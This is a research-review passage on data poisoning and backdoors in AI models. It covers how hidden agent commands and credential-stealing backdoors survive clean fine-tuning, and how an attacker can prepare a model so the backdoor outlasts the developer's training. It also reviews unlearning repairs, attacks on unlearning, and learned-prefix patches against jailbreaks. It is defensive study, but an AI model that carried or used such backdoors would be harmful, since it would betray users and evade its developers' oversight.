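
| Trigger | Measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Ordinary text | Single tries that succeeded | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
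| Rare string | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Rare string | Single tries that succeeded | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Clean fine-tuning made the attack more successful. After pretraining alone, the model rarely carried out the hidden command because it had not learned to act on requests in a chat format. Fine-tuning taught it to act as an agent, and the backdoor then worked. The two later stages had little effect on the attack's success.

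Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned one. The poisoned agents never produced the hidden command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on the test requests with the trigger removed.

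The same clean training stages can look effective against one form of poison and useless against another. A second set of poisoned documents carried the same association but presented it differently, and after the same clean training its success rate was only 3.2% by the 32-try measure.

### When the downloaded model is already backdoored

Many developers download a model and adapt it instead of pretraining their own, and may hope that their training will remove anything a previous owner has hidden in it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with three coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They gave each model a backdoor that sent the user's stored credentials to an attacker, and it worked on all 100 test prompts. They then trained the models to fix software bugs, as a developer unaware of the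 backdoor might.

After 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning, the attack's success rate had fallen to 8% in the 3-billion-weight model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. Reinforcement learning left these figures almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The rise amounts to six prompts, and the researchers do not know whether it would happen again. Reinforcement learning may have made little difference because the reward depended only on the agent's bug fix, with full credit for one that worked and partial credit for one that resembled the correct fix. If the training tasks never contained the trigger, the agent was never penalised for how it would respond to it.

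Zhan and colleagues also offer an explanation of why clean fine-tuning weakens some backdoors more than others. Let $L_b$ measure how far the model is from carrying out the hidden behaviour when it sees the trigger, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let $L_c$ measure its error on the clean data. One small step of clean training, of size $\eta$, changes $L_b$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

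If clean training and backdoor training push the weights in opposite directions, the dot product of their gradients is negative, so clean training raises $L_b$ and weakens the backdoor. If the directions are unrelated, the dot product is near zero and clean training has little effect on the backdoor. If the dot product is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

The researchers measured a scaled version of this product before the developer's training began. It was negative in all three models, which is consistent with the fall in the backdoor's success. The 7-billion-weight model had the value closest to zero. It also started with the strongest backdoor and kept more of it than the other models did. Three models are too few to confirm the pattern, and the formula describes a single training step, while the gradients change over thousands of steps.

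An attacker can also use this relationship. Before the developer received the backdoored 7-billion-weight model, the researchers trained it further to make the product slightly positive. The attack then succeeded 74% of the time after the developer's fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. With the same preparation, the attack on the 30-billion-weight model succeeded 36% of the time after both stages. Clean training is therefore much less effective when the attacker expects it.

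Training for longer made little difference unless the data was new. When the team gave the ordinary backdoored 7-billion-weight model another 3,100 steps on the same clean examples, success fell from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 steps brought it to 16%. When they switched to examples that the model had not seen, it fell from 17% to 2% after 3,100 steps. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that once a model has learned its clean examples almost perfectly, $\nabla L_c$ is close to zero, so further training on them changes very little. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the run with new data was longer and its examples were failed attempts at fixing bugs. The team also did not check how well the model still did its normal work afterwards.

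One of these backdoors did noticeably reduce programming performance. The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the poisoning and only 20 afterwards. A developer who knew the original score would have had good reason to be suspicious.

### Why the results differ

Further training seems to work best when the clean data deal with the hidden behaviour itself. Sanderson and colleagues hid a tendency to comply with harmful requests, then trained the model on pairs of safer and less safe answers to such requests. Souly and colleagues countered unwanted German with examples of answering in English. In both cases, the attack's success rate fell close to zero in most of the models. The post-training that Hu and colleagues used also contained safety examples, but learning to refuse a harmful question in a chat has little to do with choosing which command to write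 for a routine task. *Sleeper Agents* is the main exception, because its safety training targeted the hidden behaviour and still failed to remove it.

The effect of further training also depends on when the poison enters. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with a few dozen examples just before the clean stage, while Hu and colleagues spread about half a million documents on many topics throughout pretraining. Souly and colleagues suggest that their GPT-3.5 backdoor was easy to weaken partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights. But poison added during pretraining is not always harder to remove, as the failed attack by Zhang and colleagues shows.

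DPO stages can also differ in their settings. The one that left Hu's backdoor intact took 25 minutes on eight processors and made roughly 220 updates. Sanderson and colleagues used a step size five times as large. Their DPO stage may have removed more of the poisoned data's effects partly because it changed the model more, but neither team tested the other's settings.

In Hu's results, ordinary text worked far more often as a trigger than the rare string did, and much of this gap comes from how each trigger related to the user's request. With ordinary text, the request and the trigger called for similar actions, such as setting up a machine. The rare string had to divert the agent from an unrelated task, which is presumably harder to learn.

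The choice of measure can make the same backdoor look weak or strong. If every try had an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

$$1 - (1 - q)^{32}$$

A backdoor that works in 1% of tries would then score 27%. In practice, successes cluster on certain requests and in certain training runs, which lowers the score. For the rare string, the formula would turn a rate of 1.8% per try into 44%, but Hu and colleagues observed 10.5%. Their 32-try measure suits an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success. Zhan and colleagues gave each prompt a single try, so their 20% is comparable to the figure of about 51%, not 92.7%.

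Model size has no consistent effect across the studies. In Hu's experiment, the ordinary trigger's success rate after all three clean stages was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Larger models also kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents*, and in the PPO tests of Sanderson and colleagues only the smallest model resisted. But in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the middle-sized model kept its backdoor best, although the largest belonged to a newer model family, so size was not the only difference.

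### What small models cannot show

Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, because it worsened with size across the three models they tested. The largest of the three has 4 billion weights. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of larger size from that of less training per weight.

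Companies also put frontier models through far more post-training than any of these teams could afford. Many add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues did not test its effect on poison. This additional clean training could remove more of the poison's effects. But *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted most in larger models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and those models resemble frontier models more closely than any in the newer experiments.

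The figure of 250 documents comes from models that learned to produce gibberish and were tested before any post-training. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs with their agents, and the hidden command never appeared after any of the clean stages. They do not report results from before fine-tuning for these runs, so it is unclear whether clean training removed the backdoor or the models had never learned it. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, one 4-billion-weight agent still produced the command for 1.4% of requests after all three stages.

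The researchers in all these studies also knew the trigger, which developers of production systems usually don't, so they could track the attack's success rate and see when it stopped falling. A developer who only suspects poisoning can keep adding clean data but cannot measure this rate, and ordinary tests may look normal throughout. Without other evidence about the trigger or the bad data, the developer cannot tell whether the repair has worked and would need to rely on other protections, such as checking an agent's commands before they run.

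## Experiments: removing the influence of bad data from a trained model

Developers who do not know which records were bad can repair a model by training it further on clean data, but those who have found some of the bad records can do more. The usual steps are to find bad records, trace how far their effects reach, delete or rewrite the records in the dataset, and then change the model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from them. Most research concerns the last step, but its success depends heavily on how many of the bad records the developer has found, and on which ones.

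### Finding the records and tracing their effects

A dataset of web text or images is usually too large for people to check in full. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) assumes that the developer carefully inspects a random sample instead. The bad records in the sample are typical of all the bad records, but may be only a small fraction of them.

An investigation can also start from a wrong answer, such as a stop sign that a deployed classifier labelled as a speed limit sign. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, trace such an answer back to the training images behind it. They start from an influence function, which estimates how much a training record $z_i$ affected the model's error on one input $z$:

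$$\text{Infl}(z_i, z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i)$$

The two gradients show how training on each item would change the weights, and $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the error, adjusts for how sharply the error curves in different directions. Alone, this score flagged too many clean images and often missed poisoned ones. Li and colleagues therefore altered the misclassified image in several ways, such as blurring or rotating it, and gave it a random label each time. The scores of poisoned images fell after these changes, while those of clean images showed no clear trend, so the method flags images whose scores fall almost every time.

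The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets with 50,000 small training images each, using three kinds of poison. After the flagged images were deleted and the model was retrained, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of dataset and poison. The next-best methods achieved this in three. The method also flags many clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test it found all 500 poisoned images, but only 13.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so a developer would also delete roughly 3,300 clean ones. That is a small share of the 50,000 images, and accuracy hardly changed.

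The share of poisoned images a developer must find varies by attack. One attack spreads a faint pattern across the whole picture, and retraining removed its effect only when nearly all the poisoned images were gone. Another, called Witches' Brew, alters pictures subtly and leaves their labels correct. On CIFAR-10 the method found only 19.4% of these images, but deleting them reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while deleting the other 80.6% left it at 100%. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the wrong answer, they missed the images that mattered and the attack still worked. Saving the input that first exposed a fault is therefore worthwhile.

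The developer also has to work out which models learned from the bad records. If a training log shows when a model first trained on one, retraining can start from the last checkpoint before that point. If the bad records are scattered throughout the dataset, every late checkpoint will have been trained on some of them. Copies of the dataset and fine-tuned versions of the model will need separate repairs.

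### Ways to change the model, and what they cost

Full retraining without the bad records takes about as much compute as the original training. Researchers use it as the standard for judging methods that need less compute, most of which they designed to handle people's legal requests to have their personal data deleted.

Exact unlearning guarantees the same result as retraining. SISA is the best-known way to reduce the computation it requires. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) classes SISA as an exact method that speeds up retraining by dividing the data. The developer splits the dataset into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. A record influences only the model trained on its shard, so removing the record requires retraining only that model. The developer can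 also train on each shard in slices and save a checkpoint before each slice, which shortens retraining further.

With 20 equal shards, removing one record takes at most about a twentieth of the original computation. The saving disappears quickly when there are more bad records. If $k$ of them fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

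If 10 bad records are spread at random over 20 shards, about 8 shards need retraining on average, and with 400 records practically all 20 do. Goel and colleagues make the same point about exact methods in general. A developer can limit the problem by keeping all data from one supplier in one shard, but only before training. SISA cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, and running 20 large language models for every request would be very expensive.

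Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights. Many methods take further gradient steps. The simplest continues training on the data that remain after the deletion. Gradient ascent does the reverse of training on the bad records, moving the weights in the direction that increases the error on them:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, x_{\text{bad}})$$

The error can keep rising without limit, so too many of these steps wreck the model. Other methods combine the two, or reset the last few layers and train those again. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the bad records and match them on the rest. All of these methods save money only if they need far fewer steps than retraining.

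Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no training at all. It first measures how important each weight is, meaning how sensitive the model's error is to that weight. Let $A_i$ be the importance of weight $i$ for the training data as a whole and $B_i$ its importance for the bad records that the developer has found. In its simplest form, SSD shrinks a weight if $B_i$ exceeds $A_i$ by more than a chosen factor $c$:

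$$w_i \to \frac{A_i}{B_i}\, w_i \quad \text{if } B_i > c\,A_i$$

With $c = 10$, a weight that is 40 times as important for the bad records as for the data in general shrinks to 1/40 of its value, while one that is only five times as important does not change. Most of the computation goes into calculating $A_i$, which requires a pass over the training data, but the developer can store the result and reuse it.

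### When the developer has found only part of the bad data

Goel and colleagues gave the name corrective unlearning to the problem of removing the harm done by bad training data when only part of that data is known. If $S_m$ is the set of manipulated training records and $S_f$ the part of it that the developer has found, the share found is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

A method receives the trained model, the training data and $S_f$. Goel and colleagues judge it by the model's accuracy on the kind of input the manipulation affected, such as pictures with the trigger, and by its accuracy on everything else. In privacy cases $\alpha$ is 1, because the person asking for deletion says which records to remove, so retraining without those records is ideal. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the retrained model still learns from the bad records that nobody found.

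Goel and colleagues ran one test on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They manipulated 500 by turning a small patch in the bottom-right corner white and changing the label to one chosen class. If the developer finds 400 of these ($\alpha = 0.8$), deletes them and retrains from scratch, the remaining 49,600 images still include 100 poisoned ones, or 0.2%, which was enough to keep the backdoor working. When less than 80% were found, retraining brought no improvement. The trends were similar when only 0.2% of the images were poisoned initially, so the 100 leftover images can probably plant the backdoor on their own. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, a small number of poisoned documents was also enough, however much clean text surrounded them.

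Goel and colleagues accept that the 400 known images may be used to find the other 100 when the manipulation is easy to spot, but they cite learning theory results suggesting that this can be impossible when the known set is small and the manipulation is well hidden. Each CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can choose a subtler mark than a white patch.

SSD removed this backdoor when only 50 of the 500 poisoned images (10%) had been found. All the poisoned images share the same trigger patch, so the weights that connect it to the false label are the same for the 50 known images as for the 450 unknown ones. The unknown images are also too few to affect the average importance of those weights across the dataset much, so SSD does not protect those weights by mistake. However, SSD also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, by 8.9 percentage points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and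 by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

Goel and colleagues also tested SSD on a different kind of bad data. They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, 5,000 images in all. This resembles an honest mistake, such as labellers misreading their instructions. SSD brought no improvement, whereas full retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the wrong labels. SSD damps a few weights, which removes a fault only if the fault is concentrated in them, and the importance scores suggest that this one was not. In the backdoored model, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important for the known bad images as for the rest of the data. In the mislabelled model, the highest ratio was below 200, and no small group of weights stood out.

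None of the methods tested handled both manipulations well when 80% or less of the bad data had been found. SCRUB did unusually well on a set of medical images labeled as showing cancer or not. With only two possible labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one leaves only the right one. All of the models were image classifiers, far smaller than current AI systems.

### When the developer knows every bad record

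Unlearning can fail even when no poisoned records are missing. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave eight approximate methods every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and on a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. No method removed the effects of every attack.

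One attack was meant to make the classifier worse at everything. With 1,250 poisoned images in its training data, the classifier had 69.6% accuracy on test images, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poisoned images. Continued training on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, and SCRUB raised it to 84.2%. Resetting and retraining the last layers lowered accuracy to 43.3%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 10%, the same as random guessing.

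Continued training worked fairly well against this attack but usually failed against attacks on particular images. Gradient ascent helped against those attacks in the image classifier, but it did not help in GPT-2. Two methods helped against one kind of poison in a GPT-2 that chose between two labels, but they did not remove a backdoor from a GPT-2 that wrote its answer as text. A developer could not use success in one of these cases to predict the result in another.

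Pawelczyk and colleagues also introduced a more sensitive test of whether any influence remains. Before training, they add a faint random pattern $\xi$ to each chosen picture. The patterns do almost nothing to the model's accuracy, but they leave traces in its weights. After the attempted unlearning, the researchers take the original picture without the pattern and calculate $g$, the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels. They then measure how closely $g$ lines up with the pattern:

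$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the noise. If the model has kept no trace, $g$ and $\xi$ are unrelated and $I$ averages zero across the pictures, with a standard deviation of one. An average clearly above zero means that the picture still influences the model. By this test none of the methods had fully unlearned the poisoned pictures in the image classifier. Most had looked successful on the usual test, which checks whether the model's error on a record is suspiciously low.

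The paper offers two explanations for the failures. First, poisoned samples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary samples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. Second, the shift they cause is nearly at right angles to the directions in which clean data move the weights, so training on clean data barely reverses it. Zhan and colleagues' formula for clean fine-tuning also implies this. If this is correct, a repair has to use the poisoned samples themselves.

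Pawelczyk and colleagues checked both explanations on linear and logistic regression, where the best weights are easy to calculate, so it is less certain that they hold for whole neural networks. More unlearning steps helped one method, which adds random noise as it trains, but also reduced GPT-2's accuracy by about 10%. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) supports the general finding with a larger comparison. It tested 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that their success at removing poison depended strongly on the type of attack.

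### Methods that need fewer of the bad records

Several groups have since tried to improve on these results. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) keeps SSD's basic idea but calculates importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so it damps fewer weights by mistake. It also changes the stopping rule, damping more and more weights until the model's agreement with the false labels on the known bad records has fallen to a fifth of its original level. Accuracy on the training data is a misleading guide to when to stop, because the undiscovered bad records still carry false labels, and a successful repair lowers the model's measured accuracy on them.

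The table gives averages for backdoors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "Healed" is the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy it would achieve after retraining without any of the poison. The first two columns of figures average over cases where 10% to 100% of the poison was found.

| Repair | Poison healed (%) | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Poison healed when only one bad image is known (%) |
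| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.2 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Full retraining without the known bad images | 40.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 |
| SSD | 83.4 | −5.7 | 18.2 |
| *Potion* | 93.7 | −1.4 | 68.0 |

Retraining does very little until the developer has found most of the poison and works fully once all of it is removed, a difference that the figure for retraining doesn't show. The last column is perhaps the most striking, since one known image was often enough for a substantial repair. *Potion* was also fast, taking about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 141 for retraining. A single run of SSD took about 4 seconds, but Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings to find the best one, which at that speed would take longer than retraining.

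Schoepf and colleagues extended their tests to a larger image model and to two other triggers, one of which appeared in a different corner each time. They did not test swapped labels, on which SSD had failed. Li and colleagues tested damping with a list of bad records that included many clean ones. SSD and SCRUB removed the poison but considerably reduced the model's accuracy. Full retraining and continued training worked much better with this list. A cautious developer might therefore use damping when the list is short and reliable, and retrain when it is long and doubtful.

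*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method, Cognac, for graph neural networks. These models learn from linked records, such as the accounts in a social network, so a bad record also affects what the model learns about the records linked to it. Older unlearning methods for these models failed even when every manipulated record was known. Cognac worked when only 5% of them had been found, and it was more effective than retraining without the known ones and eight times as efficient. It is unclear whether this would carry over to images or text, where records have no explicit links.

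Newatia and colleagues designed RELOAD for cases where the developer has already deleted the bad records. It requires the total gradient over the dataset, saved at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient of the remaining data from this total gives the gradient of the deleted records. RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step using that result, resets the weights most closely tied to the deleted records, and then fine-tunes the model. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 poisoned images, RELOAD largely restored accuracy when the developer had identified only 10 of them.

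*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) helps make sense of these mixed results by classifying repairs along two dimensions: the share of the bad data that the developer has found, and how regular the bad data are. A backdoor trigger is very regular because every bad record contains the same pattern. Random wrong labels have no pattern, so the model has to memorise them one by one. Earlier methods failed predictably outside the cases they were designed for. REM adds new neurons to the network, steers the influence of the bad data into them and then removes them. It performed well across both dimensions, but again only in image classifiers.

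### Repair without the training data

A company that downloads a model usually does not have the data behind it, and even the original developer may have deleted them. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a repair for this situation, called CUTS. The developer makes a small set of new examples with the suspected fault, for instance by adding the trigger to some pictures and giving them the attacker's label. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on this set makes the fault worse. The difference between the two sets of weights shows roughly which direction the fault lies in, and the developer moves the original weights the other way:

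$$w_{\text{repaired}} = w - a\,(w_{\text{worse}} - w)$$

The developer raises $a$ until the backdoor works on at most 1% of the new examples.

Mozafari and colleagues tested CUTS on CLIP, an image model pretrained on a very large set of pictures, after training it further on poisoned data. They scored each repair by multiplying the model's accuracy by the share of triggered pictures on which the attack failed, so a perfect repair would score 100. CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of a model never trained on the poisoned data. Brief fine-tuning on clean pictures scored zero because the backdoor still worked almost every time.

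*Potion* averaged 54.5, which understates how well it can work. It did very well when 2% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, as in its original tests, but reduced the model's accuracy to chance when 10% or 20% were. The researchers also ran it without the original training data, which it normally uses to protect the good weights.

CUTS requires the developer to know what kind of fault to imitate, including the trigger, which is often unknown. It also relies on the earlier large-scale training. In networks that started from random weights and then learned from wrong labels, it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling mistakes, CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on a small set of correctly labelled pictures reached 71.6%. When the fault is ordinary label noise, a developer who can obtain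 correct labels may do better with fine-tuning.

### Language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The main exception is Pawelczyk and colleagues' work with GPT-2, which is far smaller than the models that companies now use. Success is also harder to define for language models. Much research on unlearning in these models tries to stop them from repeating particular facts or texts, but models usually learn a behaviour from poisoned data instead. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", regards poisoning as an especially informative test because a model may stop reproducing the bad records and still show the behaviour it learned from them.

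Newatia and colleagues used RELOAD to remove facts about a few invented authors from Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, in under eight minutes. RELOAD could also make the model forget 5% or 10% of the authors instead of 1%, but this left the model less useful. Their experiments on correcting poisoned data, however, used much smaller models.

*BackFlush* (2026) directly targets backdoors in language models and does not require the developer to know the trigger. The developer trains the model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, which is meant to remove the hidden backdoor at the same time. Plain gradient ascent damaged the weights indiscriminately, so the method instead rotates the model's internal representation of words, which is a gentler change.

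A developer can also rewrite the training text before fine-tuning, as *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) does. For each training example, its system looks up similar examples in a trusted collection and gives them to a second language model, which rewrites the original to resemble them. Because the system rewrites every example, the developer does not need to know which ones are bad, and a low $\alpha$ is not a problem.

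The experiments used five backdoor attacks on four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Rewriting with the trusted examples reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, compared with 40.2% for rewriting without them and 49.0% for the best defence that did not involve rewriting. In a timing test on one model, rewriting increased the total time for preparation, training and answering by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes.

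These are the most extensive results here for language models, but they concern preventing backdoors rather than removing them. To repair a model that has already learned a backdoor, the developer would have to return to a clean checkpoint and retrain on the rewritten text. The trigger also still worked 30.7% of the time, and 44.6% of the time on one model. The test covered small fine-tuning datasets. Rewriting trillions of words of pretraining text would cost much more, and the rewriting model would introduce its own errors and tendencies throughout.

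### Attacks on the repair itself

Someone who can add data to a model's training set and later ask for their deletion can also attack the unlearning process. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, show how to make it expensive. Their target is a method for linear models that comes with a mathematical guarantee. For any set $T$ of possible models, the guarantee limits how much more likely unlearning is to produce a model in $T$ than retraining would be:

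$$P(\text{unlearned} \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(\text{retrained} \in T) + \delta$$

The same must hold with the two models exchanged. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can reliably tell the two results apart.

To keep this promise, the method makes a quick approximate update for each deletion and tracks an upper limit on the total error. When that limit passes a threshold, the method retrains the model from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as an update. In normal use, it may handle as many as 10,000 deletions before retraining. The attacker submits records with carefully calculated changes that make the estimated error jump when the developer removes them. The changes are small and the labels stay correct, so a person checking the data is unlikely to notice them. The attacker then asks for the records to be deleted, which forces the developer to retrain much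 sooner.

The same weakness could affect any method whose running time depends on which records it removes. With SISA, for example, an attacker with many accounts could spread records over all the shards and then request the deletion of every record. Full retraining at least takes a predictable amount of compute, and a developer can limit the damage by handling requests in batches.

Attackers can also use deletion requests to corrupt a model. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker chooses which records the model should forget so that, after unlearning, its reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A developer who accepts reports of bad data from the public therefore has to check the reports as carefully as the data, and retest the model after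 acting on them.

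## Experiments: fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged

When an attack is already in use, retraining or unlearning may take too long. A developer can respond sooner by changing only the model's inputs or outputs.

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. This takes minutes but often achieves little. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan et al., 2025) tested a one-line instruction, such as "Generate safe responses," on several small models. On Llama-2, the share of test prompts that drew at least one toxic answer in 25 tries fell only from 99.2% to 83.1%. An instruction worked better against openly harmful requests, cutting the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 68% to 28.1%. Three kinds of jailbreak succeeded every time, with or without the instruction.

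### A prefix of 50 learned vectors

A language model converts each token it reads into a vector, a list of numbers. A written instruction can supply only the vectors that belong to real tokens. Arif and colleagues instead put 50 extra vectors in front of the user's prompt and let training choose the numbers in them. In the version of Llama-2 with about 6.7 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix is tiny by comparison:

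$$\frac{50 \times 4{,}096}{6.7 \text{ billion}} = \frac{204{,}800}{6.7 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.003\%$$

Training looks for the prefix $P$ that makes the desired answers most probable:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p_w(y \mid [P; x])$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer the model should give, and $[P; x]$ is the prefix followed by the prompt. The weights $w$ stay fixed. The answers $y$ come from a safer model, which can belong to a different model family because the method requires only the text it generates.

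The first stage trains the prefix to make the original model reproduce the safer model's answers token by token. The second stage uses DPO, the preference method described earlier, with the safer model's answer marked as better than the original model's. Arif and colleagues discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe or the "better" one was itself unsafe. Imitation alone left toxicity almost unchanged, while DPO alone reduced it but made the text much less fluent. When training began from the vectors of a written safety instruction, 82% of prompts produced no toxic answer, compared with 34% when it began from random numbers.

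All values in the table are percentages, and lower is better. Toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25 tries, bias is the share of sentences containing gendered words, and harmfulness is the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Test | Model | Original | With an instruction | With the prefix | Safer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
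| Toxicity | Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxicity | Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Bias | Llama-2-7B | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias | Vicuna-7B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | Vicuna-13B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmfulness | Gemma-9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmfulness | Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmfulness | Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The improvements are large, but some of the figures should be read with caution. In another experiment in the same paper, also with 25 tries per prompt, a toxicity prefix on Llama-2 left 43% of prompts with a toxic answer, rather than 12.5%.

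The bias result is partly superficial. Arif and colleagues also measured how unevenly each model divides its next-word probability between male and female words, on a scale where 0 means equally. The prefix lowered this from 0.64 to 0.26 in Vicuna-7B but only from 0.45 to 0.43 in Vicuna-13B, which had stopped writing gendered words even though its probabilities still favoured one gender nearly as much as before. The patched Vicuna-7B also gave nearly identical answers to two sample prompts, one about a friend who likes grey and the other about a friend who likes collecting, so the prefix may be producing a stock reply.

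In the harmfulness test, none of the 320 attempts succeeded. If the requests were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.9%, since 320 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty at that rate. Attackers do not choose requests at random, so their success rate could be higher. The prefix also stopped all three kinds of jailbreak in 100 test cases. One kind was an automated attack that revised its request up to five times, which is a much weaker test than the roughly 250 rewrites that He and colleagues allowed for prompt injection. Arif and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

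More importantly, they did not measure how often the refusal prefix makes a model refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would also score zero, and this prefix was trained only on examples where the desired answer was a refusal. They did use MMLU to check how the toxicity prefix affects general knowledge. Scores barely changed on the two Llama models but fell from 49.4% to 44.0% on Aya-23. The steering experiments of Canesse and colleagues showed that wrongful refusals can rise sharply while MMLU scores stay steady.

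### Adapters, and more than one fix at a time

An adapter is a small set of extra weights inside the model's layers. In LoRA, a common type, the model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ is $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$, so together they contain $2 \times 4{,}096 \times r$ numbers. With $r = 16$, that is about 131,000, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

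Arif and colleagues trained adapters on the same data they used for the toxicity prefix. An adapter with 40 million parameters, about 200 times as many as the prefix, reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. It slowed the model's answers by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. An adapter with 2.5 million parameters reduced toxicity by 69% and slowed answers almost as much as the larger adapter. An operator can avoid the delay by permanently adding $BA$ to $W$, but this changes the model's weights and makes the fix harder to remove.

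Training the prefix took about 1.7 hours of GPU time, and the file is 4.71 MB, compared with 13 GB for the whole model. A supplier could therefore send out a fix within hours of finding a flaw, if a safe enough model already exists to supply the answers.

These prefixes interfered with each other, which software patches usually don't. With the toxicity prefix alone, 43% of prompts got a toxic answer. When Arif and colleagues trained that prefix further to reduce gender bias, the figure rose to 58%, whether or not they mixed in the earlier toxicity examples. It reached 85% when they added refusal of harmful requests as a third goal. Placing three separately trained prefixes one after another gave 93%, and averaging three prefixes gave 99%. With the averaged prefix, the model also handled only 8% of harmful requests safely, fewer than with no prefix. These results contradict Arif and colleagues'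 conclusion that prefixes for different risks can simply be joined together.

### Filters and the firewall comparison

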